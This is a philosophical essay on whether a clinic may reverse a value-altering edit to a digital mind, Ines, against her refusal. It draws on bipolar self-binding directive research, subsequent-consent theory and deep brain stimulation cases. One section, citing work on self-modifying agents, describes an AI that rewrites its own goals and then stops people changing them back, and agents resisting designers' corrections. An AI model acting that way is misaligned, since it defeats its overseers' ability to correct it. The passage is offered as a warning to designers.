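### Why do people with bipolar disorder want to bind themselves?

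A much larger British survey supports this explanation. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed answers from 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. The charity Bipolar UK had sent the questionnaire to its mailing list in 2017. One question described a "self-binding statement", which says that a person wants others to respect her care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. 77 percent said this was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 percent were neutral, and 10 percent said it probably or definitely was not.

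People approve of the idea more readily than they adopt it. Van Melle and Scholten, citing the same survey, report that 69 percent favoured having a self-binding clause in their own directive. Hindley and colleagues' earlier report on the survey, *Why have I not been told about this?* (2019), found that 88 percent wanted to plan their care before losing capacity, but 64 percent had not done so.

These percentages may overstate support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only 5.6 percent of the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers as well as patients. Respondents were mostly white and well educated, and were interested enough in planning ahead to finish a long questionnaire about it. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged a few respondents to agree.

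The reasons people gave are more useful for Ines's case than the percentages. Gergel and colleagues had usable written explanations from 565 respondents, of whom 463 supported self-binding, 65 rejected it and 37 were ambivalent. Support in this group was 82 percent, slightly higher than among all respondents, partly because ambivalent people were less likely to explain their answers.

Of the supporters, 89 percent said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite shift from being well to being ill, after which they could no longer make sound decisions. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Far fewer supporters mentioned practical benefits such as faster treatment or a lower risk of suicide. Gergel and colleagues found this striking because British mental health law is based mainly on risk, while these patients justified compulsion mainly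 by their loss of judgement.

Of the 65 who rejected the idea, 26 disagreed with this account of illness, saying that their thinking during an episode could still be valid. One described mania as a happy and productive state in which important parts of life moved forward, and feared that a psychiatrist would never accept this. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. About half of the 65 raised practical objections, for example that a person might change her mind while well and forget to update the document. One was afraid of what a controlling family might do with the document.

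Experience of compulsion did not turn people against self-binding. Among those who explained their views, 36 percent of supporters and 25 percent of opponents had been detained at some point. The second figure represents only 16 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But Hindley and colleagues found that people who had received compulsory treatment were more interested in self-binding, as were people who trusted mental health services. Signers need that trust because they are giving those services power over them at a time when they will object.

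### Do academic writers disagree for the same reasons?

Academics are more divided than patients over self-binding directives. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 articles, found by searching nine databases, that discuss reasons for or against these directives. The review counts every reason an article mentions, even if the article's author rejects it, so the counts show which arguments writers discuss, not how many writers accept them.

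| Reasons for | Articles | Reasons against | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes autonomy | 38 | Diminishes autonomy | 26 |
| Improves wellbeing and reduces harm | 24 | Too hard to put into practice | 21 |
| Improves relationships | 15 | Capacity is difficult to assess | 18 |
| Justifies coercion | 14 | Raises problems about personal identity | 18 |
| Has support from patients and professionals | 6 | Creates legal complications | 17 |
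| Reduces coercion | 5 | Harms the patient | 3 |

Supporters and opponents of self-binding directives both put autonomy first, but Stephenson and colleagues suggest that they may mean different things by it. Enforcing a directive can promote autonomy if that means acting on one's considered judgements and long-term plans, but takes it away if it means being able to do what one wants at the time. They think a patient deciding whether to sign should ask which kind matters more to her. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the decision to the person who is well. It doesn't help someone who has already signed and now cares more about doing what she wants.

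The review also distinguishes two kinds of directive. A capacity-sensitive directive overrides a refusal only if the patient lacks decision-making capacity when she refuses, while a capacity-insensitive directive overrides a competent refusal too. In many of the articles, the writers do not specify which kind they mean. Stephenson and colleagues think the strongest objections, including those about ranking past wishes above present ones, may apply only to capacity-insensitive directives. They recommend capacity-sensitive directives for psychiatry.

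The British respondents also seem to have had capacity-sensitive directives in mind. The survey question did not mention capacity, but Gergel and colleagues report that most of those who explained their answers assumed impaired decision-making. Only 12 respondents worried about how staff could be sure that a patient had lost capacity.

### Has anyone tested whether self-binding works?

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of self-binding directives. Only seven of the 50 articles in the review gave any empirical evidence for their conclusions, much of it about attitudes, and only one presented a full clinical case. Stephenson and colleagues call for pilot projects with safeguards, which suggests that good trials do not yet exist.

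Some claims about the benefits of self-binding directives can sound like results but are opinions or predictions. *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages*, a research summary published by Ruhr University Bochum, reports the researchers' view that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. It quotes Scholten as saying that people admitted at the start of a crisis will probably spend less time in hospital. This prediction is reasonable, and a Dutch psychologist told van Melle's team that one patient recovered more slowly the longer she waited for medication. But her case cannot show how long she would have stayed in hospital without her directive.

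There is good evidence about ordinary psychiatric advance directives, in which patients record their preferences without asking anyone to override a refusal. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial at seven mental health facilities in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and all had been compulsorily admitted within the previous year. A psychiatrist confirmed that they had capacity before they joined.

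The researchers gave 196 of the participants a form for an advance directive and offered them help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness who is trained and employed to support others. The form covered early signs of relapse, ways of coping, and preferences about treatment and support. The other 198 received information about advance directives and their usual care. This second group could also write directives, but only 7 percent did, compared with 55 percent of those offered help.

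Over the following year, 27.0 percent of the first group had at least one compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 percent of the second, a difference of about 13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 22). The first group also reported fewer symptoms, more empowerment and better recovery. Tinland and colleagues found no clear difference in quality of life or in patients' relationships with their clinicians.

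Total hospital use differed much less between the groups. In the programme group 35.7 percent had an admission of any kind, against 39.9 percent in the usual-care group, and this difference could be due to chance. Everyone admitted in the usual-care group had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 people admitted in the programme group had only voluntary ones. The programme may therefore have helped some people accept a hospital stay they would otherwise have resisted.

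It is less certain that the directives themselves reduced compulsory admissions. Only 29 people in the first group used their directive during a crisis, and staff followed it in 22 cases. Yet 26 fewer people in that group had a compulsory admission than in the other group. Some of the benefit probably came from talking to a peer worker or from thinking carefully about warning signs. Clinicians also knew which patients belonged to which group, which may have made them more reluctant to use compulsion on patients in the programme.

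The trial did not test self-binding, because it did not compare directives with and without a clause asking staff to ignore a refusal. It also counted compulsory admission as a bad outcome. Someone with a self-binding directive may have asked for early compulsory admission, so a directive that worked as intended could make the results look worse.

A fair test could give two groups the same help with an ordinary directive and randomly offer one of them the extra clause. Researchers would have to measure both the harms signers hope to prevent, such as debts, damaged relationships and long illnesses, and the distress that compulsion causes. The study would be slow in the Netherlands because, at three authorisations a month, Dutch courts would need more than ten years to authorise as many cases as the French trial had participants.

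### How far do these findings apply to Ines?

Ines's clinic would avoid most of the practical problems that Dutch patients describe. Her directive takes effect on a fixed date, so nobody has to decide whether a little excitement is the start of mania. The clinic already has the document, and it doesn't need to act within days, because the edited mind in version A is not getting worse.

The main practical reason for self-binding is also absent in version A. Psychiatric patients want early treatment because they can lose money, friends or a job with each week of mania. The edited mind faces no such losses, and the staff could spend a month discussing the decision with her without putting her in danger. That leaves a moral question patients seldom raised, which is whether an earlier wish can overrule a competent refusal.

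People who sign psychiatric self-binding directives usually know from experience what they want to prevent. In the British survey, 62 percent of those who explained their views had been in a psychiatric hospital at least once. A Dutch patient told van Melle's team that she learned more every time she became ill and used what she learned to add detail to her directive, including which drugs she could tolerate. Ines has no such experience before a first edit, so she is predicting how a mind she has never had will behave.

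Suppose Ines has spent five separate years without her love of music, and the clinic restored it each time. She would know how the edited mind behaves, what it objects to, and which accidents are likely, so she could write a much better directive for the sixth year, with exceptions for new risks like the one in version D.

Ines would still lack the experience many psychiatric patients have of what happens when nobody steps in soon enough, and of having to pay the debts or repair the friendships afterwards. If the clinic has always restored her on time, she has never seen how her life would go if it didn't. She might come to regret the loss of music after three years, or she might be happy for the rest of her life, and she can't tell which from five years that all ended in reversion.

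A record of earlier refusals could even strengthen the edited mind's case. When a bipolar patient again stops sleeping and starts making grand plans, the familiar pattern is evidence that the illness has returned. But if the edited mind refuses calmly every year, for the same good reasons, the pattern looks more like a settled opinion that Ines reaches whenever the longing is absent.

People who sign psychiatric directives can also expect their usual outlook to return by itself, which helps hospitals learn from mistakes. When Dutch staff ignore a directive, the patient can complain after recovering, as the man who wanted biperiden did. If Ines's clinic ignores her directive, the edited mind will be relieved and the signer will never come back to object. The clinic could therefore ignore every client's directive and have no dissatisfied clients. Only people considering an edit would have a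 reason to protest, and they might never learn that the directives were ignored.

The biggest difference is that psychiatric signers regard the crisis as an illness that damages their judgement. Nearly nine in ten of the British supporters gave this as a reason for self-binding. This reason does not apply in version A, because the edited mind reasons as well as the signer did. The survey therefore does not show that 77 percent of people with relevant experience would side with the signer. Respondents were asked about episodes of illness, and most of their explanations concern thinking that has gone wrong.

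By contrast, the opponents' main reason applies more strongly to version A than to psychiatry. If a person's thinking can be valid even during mania, the thinking of someone calm and well informed is valid too. Supporters of self-binding could accept this without changing their minds about psychiatric care.

Version C is closer to what the supporters described, because the edited mind in that version lacks capacity to make this decision. The comparison is still imperfect, since the patients expected illness to put them in danger, while the edited mind is content.

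Version B is harder to classify. Some respondents said that episodes change what they want as well as how they reason. One wrote that thoughts and desires "drastically change" during an episode, and that suicidal plans then seem to be "my true desires", but still wanted staff to follow the earlier plan. The edited mind in version B, Ines, might likewise say that her coldness towards her sister feels like her own attitude. The resemblance gives the signer only modest support, though, because Ines's coldness is not life-threatening and she has no past episodes to show her that it will pass, as the respondent did.

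In version D, the signer gets little support even from an advocate of self-binding, who approved of it "provided the circumstances have been foreseen". The signer had not foreseen that reversion might dull her feelings. The Dutch psychiatrist who feared writing a sham wish list was worried about the same kind of problem.

The signer's directive is what the review calls capacity-insensitive, because "whatever I then say" includes a competent refusal. The pilot projects that Stephenson and colleagues recommend would test only capacity-sensitive directives. Even very good results would be evidence about cases like version C, but not about version A.

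The research is more helpful on how to write a directive. Patients and professionals in several countries wanted somebody neutral present to guard against pressure, and the French trial suggests that many more people complete a document when someone with similar experience offers to help. Ines's clinic could introduce her to another emulation who was edited and then reverted. It should also introduce her to one who refused reversion and kept the edit, because otherwise Ines would hear only from minds that now share the signer's point of view.

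## Does approval after the reversal justify it?

A reverted emulation would probably tell Ines, "I objected at the time, but now I'm glad the clinic went ahead." Philosophers call approval given after an act "subsequent consent." It might provide the permission that the signer's earlier consent seems unable to provide once the edited mind refuses. If the staff can predict this approval, perhaps they may act on that prediction.

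### The "thank you" theory

The psychiatrist Alan Stone defended compulsory treatment in a similar way in the 1970s. His argument, which became known as the "thank you" theory, was that doctors may treat a severely ill patient against her will if the illness prevents her from deciding sensibly, the treatment is likely to help, and she can be expected to thank them once she recovers. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald) had already suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see they were right.

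If respecting a mind's autonomy means respecting its current preferences, approval that it gives only after the reversal can't justify the reversal. Davis (2004), in *Precedent autonomy and subsequent consent*, points out that living wills raise the same problem for past preferences, because doctors follow preferences that the patient no longer has. He denies that the preferences we respect must always be current, and compares respecting other preferences to celebrating an event long after it happened. His argument allows the restored mind's future approval to count, but it equally allows the signer's past wish to count, and it doesn't by itself rank either above a present refusal.

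Chwang (2009) gives the fullest defence in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. He argues that whatever gives earlier consent its moral force can also be present afterwards. For Chwang, the core of consent is an attitude of not minding, which means giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation. This differs from being pleased. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You may be very glad he did it and still want him to pay for your ruined belongings. Likewise, the restored mind's delight in her music would not amount to subsequent consent unless she also held nothing against the staff for forcing the procedure on her. She probably would hold nothing against them, since she had signed "whatever I then say".

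Chwang answers most objections to relying on later approval by showing that they apply equally to earlier consent. Critics say that bad luck can prevent later approval, for instance if lightning kills the patient before she can give it. But a surgeon who relies on earlier consent can also be unlucky, if somebody tricks him into believing that a patient agreed when she refused. We must judge both by the same standard, either what actually happened or what it was reasonable to expect.

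Another objection is that people may keep changing their minds. Chwang agrees this is hard to deal with, but it is hard before an operation too. He mentions Joel Feinberg's proposal that the most voluntary decision should count, with earlier decisions perhaps winning ties. He also mentions Gerald Dworkin's proposal that earlier consent prevails if it explicitly ruled out later dissent. Both would help the signer in version A, but Chwang doubts that either always works. He imagines a creature that is dim all its life except for five lucid minutes, when it declares its favourite red hat demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. It isn't clear that anyone should obey.

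Two of Chwang's concessions make his theory much less useful to the clinic. He accepts that approval produced by brainwashing doesn't count, because brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, and that her opinion before the brainwashing counts for more than her opinion afterward. Reversion also bypasses reasoning, and Ines's opinion just before it is her refusal. The signer's defenders can answer that the first edit bypassed her reasoning too, so the opinion that counts is the one she held before anyone changed her values. That is a good answer, but it relies on the signer's original wish, and the restored mind's approval no longer adds anything.

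Chwang also considers a seducer who ignores women's refusals because he correctly expects them not to mind afterwards. He grants that the man acts wrongly, because in matters as intimate as sex, a refusal often outweighs consent given at another time. He contrasts this with an agreement to sell a collection of Beatles albums, where a change of heart deserves less protection. Changing what a person cares about seems at least as intimate as touching their body. If so, even the best-known defender of subsequent consent has a reason to respect the edited mind's refusal.

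### Glad, but still wronged

Sun, who thinks people can always revoke consent to bodily interference, rejects subsequent consent altogether. She imagines a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose. The surgeon offers to do some cosmetic work at the same time, and the patient clearly refuses. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway. The patient wakes up, loves his new nose and doesn't want to press charges. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him.

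Chwang might reply that this patient is only grateful, and that gratitude isn't consent. Sun therefore changes the example so that the patient wakes up upset, but not enough to press charges, and no longer minds after a few years. That is the attitude Chwang requires for subsequent consent, so he seems committed to saying that the surgeon did nothing wrong. Sun finds this implausible, because whether the surgeon had consent on the day can't depend on whether the patient's anger later fades. Chwang could avoid this conclusion by treating surgery as another intimate matter in which refusals take priority. But each such exception reduces the number of cases that subsequent consent can justify, and it would be odd to make one for nose surgery but not for changes to a person's values.

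Sun says her point about timing was inspired by Elizabeth Harman's 2009 article on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Harman's argument is about a person's own choices. People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad of it later, and this often works well enough, as when someone gets out of bed to go for a run. This reasoning can fail when the choice itself creates the attachment that makes the person glad. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will probably love the child and be unable to wish that she had waited. Her gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that having a baby at fourteen was a good idea, and she would probably have been just as glad of a child born ten years later.

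The restored mind's approval could be reasonable in the same way. She will love music and be glad that she does, and she need not be confused or deceived. But her gladness doesn't show that the clinic chose well, because the clinic's choice gave her the love that makes her glad.

### Do patients come to approve of compulsory admission?

William Gardner and colleagues tested what Stone's theory predicts about psychiatric patients in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999). They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission and 267 of them again four to eight weeks after discharge. Of those who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 52 percent said in the second interview that they had needed it. Only 5 percent of those who had first thought they needed it changed their minds.

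This supports part of the theory. Patients who change their minds come to accept that they needed care much more often than they come to reject it. But the theory also predicts gratitude, and the researchers found little. Patients who had felt coerced at admission still felt later that they had been coerced, and they didn't seem grateful even when they now agreed that they had needed the hospital. On Chwang's account too, agreeing that one needed treatment is different from not minding how one got it.

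The 52 percent figure is also uncertain because 38 percent of the original patients did not take part in the second interview, and people who resent a hospital may be less willing to talk to its researchers. Assuming the same share was missing among those who had first denied needing care, the true figure could range from about 32 percent (if none of the missing patients had changed their minds) to about 70 percent (if all of them had).

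Later studies have not produced a stable figure. Katsakou and Priebe (2006), in *Outcomes of Involuntary Hospital Admission*, reviewed 18 studies and found that between 33 and 81 percent of patients later considered their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. The range may be wide partly because these are different judgments. A doctor who detains a refusing patient because the patient will approve later is therefore relying on a very uncertain prediction, and needs some other reason to think the detention is right.

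Because many recovered patients still object to having been detained, the approval of the others carries some information. A recovered patient can look back and decide that the doctors were right about her illness, that they were wrong, or that they were right but treated her badly. The treatment may have helped her recover, but nobody designed it to make her approve of being detained.

### Each choice produces a mind that approves of it

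The clinic could predict Ines's later approval with far more confidence. But its decision also determines the outlook from which she will judge it, so she will probably thank the staff whichever choice they make, and the "thank you" test justifies both.

Research on artificial agents gives a formal reason to expect this. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study idealised agents with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. At every step, an agent chooses an action and may also replace its utility function. Its behaviour depends on which utility function it uses to score the future.

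Write *u*₁ for the agent's utility function at the start, *u*₂ for the one it will have after the first step, and so on. Write *h*₁ for everything that has happened by the end of the first step and *h*₂ for everything by the end of the second. A number γ between 0 and 1 makes later events count for less. What Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

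*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

It uses its present utility function throughout, and it correctly predicts that a future self with different goals would act differently. A hedonistic agent instead scores each stage with the utility function it will have by then:

*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only changes to itself that are harmless by its present standards, *u*₁. The agent won't hand over tomorrow's decisions to a self that would, in some situation, choose an action that is worse by those standards. Every situation in the model has some chance of arising, so doing this would lower the agent's expected score. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent may still accept a change that makes it compute faster, because this leaves its behaviour essentially the same.

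The signer and the edited mind both reason roughly like realistic agents. The signer judged the years after the edit by her love of music and concluded that somebody must restore it, while the edited mind judges the same years without that love and concludes that nobody should. They can disagree without either making a mistake. The match is only rough because a perfect maximiser would not have needed the edit. It could have just worked harder, whereas Ines could not stop thinking about music at her desk.

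The result also concerns agents that change themselves. Everitt and colleagues say they don't model someone else changing an agent's utility function back, though they expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct its goals. The theorem explains why a mind would want to keep its values, but it doesn't establish whether others should let it.

The hedonistic agent better shows what is wrong with relying on later approval. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best policy is to adopt a utility function that gives everything the highest possible score. In their example, an agent meant to learn chess discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own goals. It makes itself perfectly satisfied with any outcome and then only has to stop people from changing it back.

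They offer this as a warning to designers, but it also applies to a clinic that edits minds. If later approval justified an edit, the easiest edit to justify would be one that made the mind approve of whatever anyone did to it. Stone's theory avoids this result in psychiatry mainly because doctors can't control what their patients will think of them, but an engineer might have that control over a digital mind.

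A defender of the theory could exclude approval that somebody designed, but nobody designed either the restored mind's approval or the edited mind's contentment in version A. The defender could instead count only approval that comes from values with a long natural history. That would favour the restored mind, but then the history of her values would justify the reversal, and her approval would only be a sign of that history.

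Unexpected reactions would be more informative. The restored mind could say that she loves music again but still thinks the clinic should have left her alone. This would go against her present taste, which is a good reason to take her seriously. There would be the same reason to take an edited mind seriously if she felt no longing for music but asked the clinic to restore her love of it.

### How much does a refusal reveal?

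The signer's defenders might stop relying on later approval and argue from the refusal itself. They could say that Ines would still respect the agreement if the edit had gone well, so her refusal suggests that something went wrong. An invented example shows how weak this argument can be.

Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 temporary edits and 20 percent are faulty, meaning they change something they should not have. Of the minds with faulty edits, 95 percent refuse reversion, and so do 90 percent of those with sound edits, because a mind that cares less about music also cares less about getting that interest back.

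| Response to reversion | Faulty edits | Sound edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 190 | 720 | 910 |
| Agrees | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The staff should put the chance of a fault at 20 percent before Ines answers and at 190 out of 910, or about 21 percent, after she refuses. Her refusal is therefore almost no evidence about the edit. Agreement would have been stronger evidence, because only 10 of the 90 minds that agree have faulty edits, which is about 11 percent.

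The strength of a refusal as evidence of a fault depends on how much the two groups' refusal rates differ. If only 30 percent of minds with sound edits refused, there would be 240 such refusals alongside the 190 from faulty edits, and a refusal would raise the chance of a fault to 44 percent. The staff would then have good reason to investigate. Nobody has performed such edits, so the real rates are unknown, but a high refusal rate after sound edits is a reasonable guess.

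The staff would do better to look for faults directly. They could compare her feelings about her sister and friends with a record made before the edit, or ask her to explain in her own words what she would be giving up. Suppose these checks catch 80 percent of faulty edits and wrongly flag 10 percent of sound ones, at the same rates whether or not the mind refuses. Among the 910 refusals, they would flag 152 faulty edits and 72 sound ones. A flagged mind would have a 68 percent chance of having a faulty edit, compared with about 6 percent for a mind that passed. Even a confirmed fault would not settle who may decide, because the mind in version B is still competent despite its faulty edit.

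The same arithmetic applies to approval afterwards. Suppose that, by some independent standard, 80 percent of reversions are a good idea, and that 95 percent of restored minds approve of the good ones and 90 percent approve of the bad ones. A restored mind's approval should then raise the staff's confidence that her reversion was a good idea from 80 percent to only about 81, while her disapproval should lower it to about 67. In this example, approval is less informative than disapproval, so clients' thanks on a clinic's website would be weak evidence that its reversions were good.

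### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

Doctors have already treated a patient whose state of mind depended on a device they could adjust. In *Manipulation of mental competence*, Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) describe a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in his brain. The current relieved his symptoms but had now made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to decide about his treatment. A mood stabiliser did not help.

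When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight, but he moved too poorly to leave his bed. They could find no setting in between. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the margin between these two states had narrowed as the disease advanced. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a severe disability, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

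The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, because they judged him competent in that state. He chose to have it on. They then had him legally committed to the psychiatric ward, in accordance with his wishes.

His doctors looked for a state in which he could decide and followed the decision he made in it. They did not rely on what he would say once the current was on again. He might well have said that he felt wonderful, but that would have been a poor reason to switch it on, since the current was causing both the mood and the loss of judgement. The same approach would suit version C, in which the edit has damaged Ines's ability to make this choice. It does not help in version A, because Ines can decide competently both with the edit and without it.

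His choice also shows that a person's unaltered self does not always want to stay unaltered. While his mind was clear, he chose to give up that clarity because he cared more about being able to move. Somebody who assumed that the "real" patient must want his sanity would have left him in bed against his will. But his case is not a model for either side of Ines's dispute, because he was choosing between two kinds of serious disability, and the doctors could give him what he chose without overriding a competent refusal.

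### Asking the same person in both states

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, use the Dutch case to argue that doctors should check how stimulation affects a patient's decisions. Stimulation can determine whether a patient is able to decide, as it did for the Dutch patient, or it can change what a competent patient chooses. As an example of the second effect, they imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. She understands her options equally well with her stimulator on or off, but when it is on, her mood is low and she turns down a demanding operation that might remove the cancer. When it is off, she feels able to face the operation.

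Meier and D'Sa suggest asking such a patient in both states, and they set out five ways to proceed if the answers differ. Doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer, or her earliest one. They could also record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or change the treatments on offer until she gives the same answer in both. Meier and D'Sa don't choose among these options, partly because that would require a theory of which preferences are authentic.

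Ines's clinic would face most of the same difficulties. Her usual state has been the unedited one for nearly all of her life, but if she keeps the edit for twenty years, the edited state will become the usual one. Her earliest answer is the directive and her latest is the refusal, so choosing between them by date just restates the dispute. Showing her the signer's reasons is worthwhile, and the clinic has already gone through the directive with her. But Meier and D'Sa observe that a patient who still disagrees with herself after seeing both sets of reasons has no neutral state from which to judge, because the stimulator is always either on or off.

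Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, discuss an invented patient whose loss is much like Ines's. Victor is a pianist with bipolar disorder. An implant steadies his moods but unexpectedly dulls his passion for music. Later the implant begins to damage his dexterity. Other treatments would preserve it, but he no longer cares about playing, so he keeps consenting to the implant. In another version, he stops taking a drug for a hand tremor because the tremor no longer bothers him.

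Kiener and Douglas think doctors would be reckless to simply accept either decision, even though Victor is competent, because the implant may be sustaining his consent. They would want several conversations over time, or a decision made while the implant is weakened or paused. They also suggest asking a patient beforehand how doctors should handle his later consent, which is close to what the signer did. But they accept that doctors may ultimately be unable to compel treatment.

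Their worry applies equally to the edited mind's refusal and the restored mind's approval, since a procedure sustains each. In one respect Victor is more sympathetic than the edited mind in version A, because he never asked anyone to dull his love of music. His loss was an accident, like the coldness towards her sister in version B.

A pause is the most promising of these ideas. Doctors can switch off a stimulator for an afternoon, although Meier and D'Sa note that its effects may take a few hours to fade and that some changes in the brain remain. They insist that doctors may only inform, discuss and recommend when a patient is competent, so doctors may not switch off her device just to find out what she would say. The clinic could likewise offer to restore Ines's love of music for a fortnight, after which she could decide again while she remembers both states clearly.

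The edited mind might accept that offer if the clinic promised to repeat the edit at the end of the fortnight should she prove right. But once Ines loved music again, she would probably refuse to lose that love. She would be as calm and competent as the edited mind is now, and the clinic would have a directive, signed by the edited mind, to ignore her refusal.

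## What would each position decide in four versions of the case?

The staff at Ines's clinic need a rule before philosophers agree on one, and the arguments so far suggest four. Under the directive rule, the clinic always follows the signer's directive. Under the refusal rule, it always respects a competent refusal. Under the capacity rule, which is close to Dutch psychiatric law, it follows the directive only if the edited mind can no longer make this decision. Under the authorisation rule, it follows the directive only if the edit did something the signer had not agreed to.

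| Rule | A: the edit worked | B: it also removed her concern for her sister and two friends | C: it damaged her ability to think about the edit | D: it worked, but reversion may dull her feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Revert | Revert | Revert | Revert, if staff read her words literally |
| Refusal | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | No verdict | Leave her alone |
| Capacity | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | Revert | Leave her alone |
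| Authorisation | Leave her alone | Revert, at least in part | Revert, at least in part | Leave her alone |

The refusal rule doesn't settle version C because there is no competent refusal to respect. That alone doesn't permit the clinic to go ahead. Culver and Gert argue in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* that a patient's incompetence does not by itself justify overruling her. Someone who holds the refusal rule therefore needs a further reason to revert her in version C. If that reason is the directive, they have adopted the capacity rule.

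Version C may also not require full reversion. If engineers can repair the damage without restoring Ines's old love of music, she will be able to think about that love, and the staff can ask her again. She would then be in the same position as in version A and might well refuse. Her refusal would disappoint the signer, but the capacity rule would let it stand, because the clinic was following the signer's directive only while Ines could not decide for herself.

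Partial repair is also possible in version B. The signer agreed to care less about music but never agreed to stop caring about her sister, so the authorisation rule most clearly supports restoring her concern for her sister and leaving her reduced interest in music as it is. Her directive goes further, since it covers all her former values.

In version D, the authorisation rule oddly protects Ines only because the edit worked, regardless of the danger of reverting her. If the accident in version B and the risk in version D occurred together, the rule would require the clinic to revert her, even though the procedure might permanently dull her feelings. A better rule would also require that the signer had authorised the reversion as engineers now understand it.

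### The cost of each rule

Only the directive rule gives the signer her music back in version A. Some writers on psychiatry defend this rule. *Reviving Ulysses contracts* argues that critics who call enforcement paternalistic overlook the planning such contracts involve, and that enforcing some of them may be justified. In *Ulysses arrangements in psychiatric treatment*, Bielby weighs the arguments for and against "competence-insensitive" arrangements, which override even a competent change of mind.

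The problem with the directive rule is that the signer may know less than the later self who has to live with the instruction. In version D, the instruction would override a later self who has learned something important about the procedure. Later opinions aren't always better informed, though. Dougherty describes Bethany, who withdraws permission to cross her lawn because she wrongly believes that the person asking stole her garden gnome. The directive rule makes every later reason irrelevant, so it treats Bethany's mistake and the discovery in version D alike.

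Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, offer a way to enforce some directives, but not all, against competent refusals. They point out that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who passes the usual test when she refuses treatment may still be less competent than she was when she signed. That could matter in a mild form of version C, but not in version A, where the edited mind reasons as well as the signer did.

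The refusal rule worked against J.S., the patient with schizophrenia who agreed to an experimental programme and then refused the drug. According to Futility Closet, the research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override his refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his old medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance. His regret is better evidence than a restored mind's thanks would be, because the experimental drug had no part in producing it.

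If the clinic respects Ines's refusal, she will probably never feel such regret. The cost will fall on people who decide against a useful edit because they can't be sure of coming back. Suppose that, on the signer's own scale, a year of better research is worth 10 points, losing music for good would cost her 40, and nine in ten edited minds refuse reversion. If the clinic honours refusals, she faces an expected loss of 0.9 × 40 = 36 points for a gain of 10, and she should turn the edit down. She should accept it only if the chance of a refusal is below 25 percent. (These figures are invented, and they ignore whatever a single year without music costs her.)

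Engineers might avoid much of this problem by designing the edit to fade after twelve months, so that nobody has to alter a mind that objects. The edited mind would then need a new procedure to stay as she is, and a right to refuse interference doesn't usually include a right to make others perform a procedure. But she could ask the engineers to stop the edit from fading, and it isn't obvious that they would be leaving her alone if they let it fade.

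The capacity rule, like Dutch law, does not help the signer in version A, the outcome she wrote her directive for. It also relies heavily on one assessment. If the edited mind barely passes, her refusal is final, but if she barely fails, the decision can be based on a document from last year. Culver and Gert would reject such a sharp line from both directions, since they think overruling fully competent patients is sometimes justified. Such cases presumably involve serious harm, which Ines does not face in version A.

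The authorisation rule requires someone to judge what the signer authorised, and everyone available has an interest in the answer. The clinic would like to find that its edit went to plan, and the edited mind in version B would like to find that the signer accepted some side effects. Dougherty observes that a person is the final authority on what she wants now but has less authority over what she meant in the past, so the edited mind's word can't settle the matter.

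Some side effects will be hard to classify, even for an impartial judge. Suppose Ines and her sister used to play duets every Sunday, but after the edit Ines stops going and they drift apart. Her coldness could be an accident, or it could be the expected result of no longer having music to bring them together. If every unplanned change counts as a departure, the clinic may revert nearly everyone, because few edits will be exact. The rule then becomes hard to distinguish from the directive rule.

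Even an obvious fault in the edit doesn't by itself justify ignoring a competent refusal. A surgeon who leaves a patient with an unexpectedly numb hand should offer to repair it, but he may not operate while the patient refuses. The clinic has the signer's written consent to a repair, which the surgeon may lack. But that consent is a year old and Ines has withdrawn it, so defenders of the authorisation rule still have to show why a fault in the edit would bring the consent back into force.

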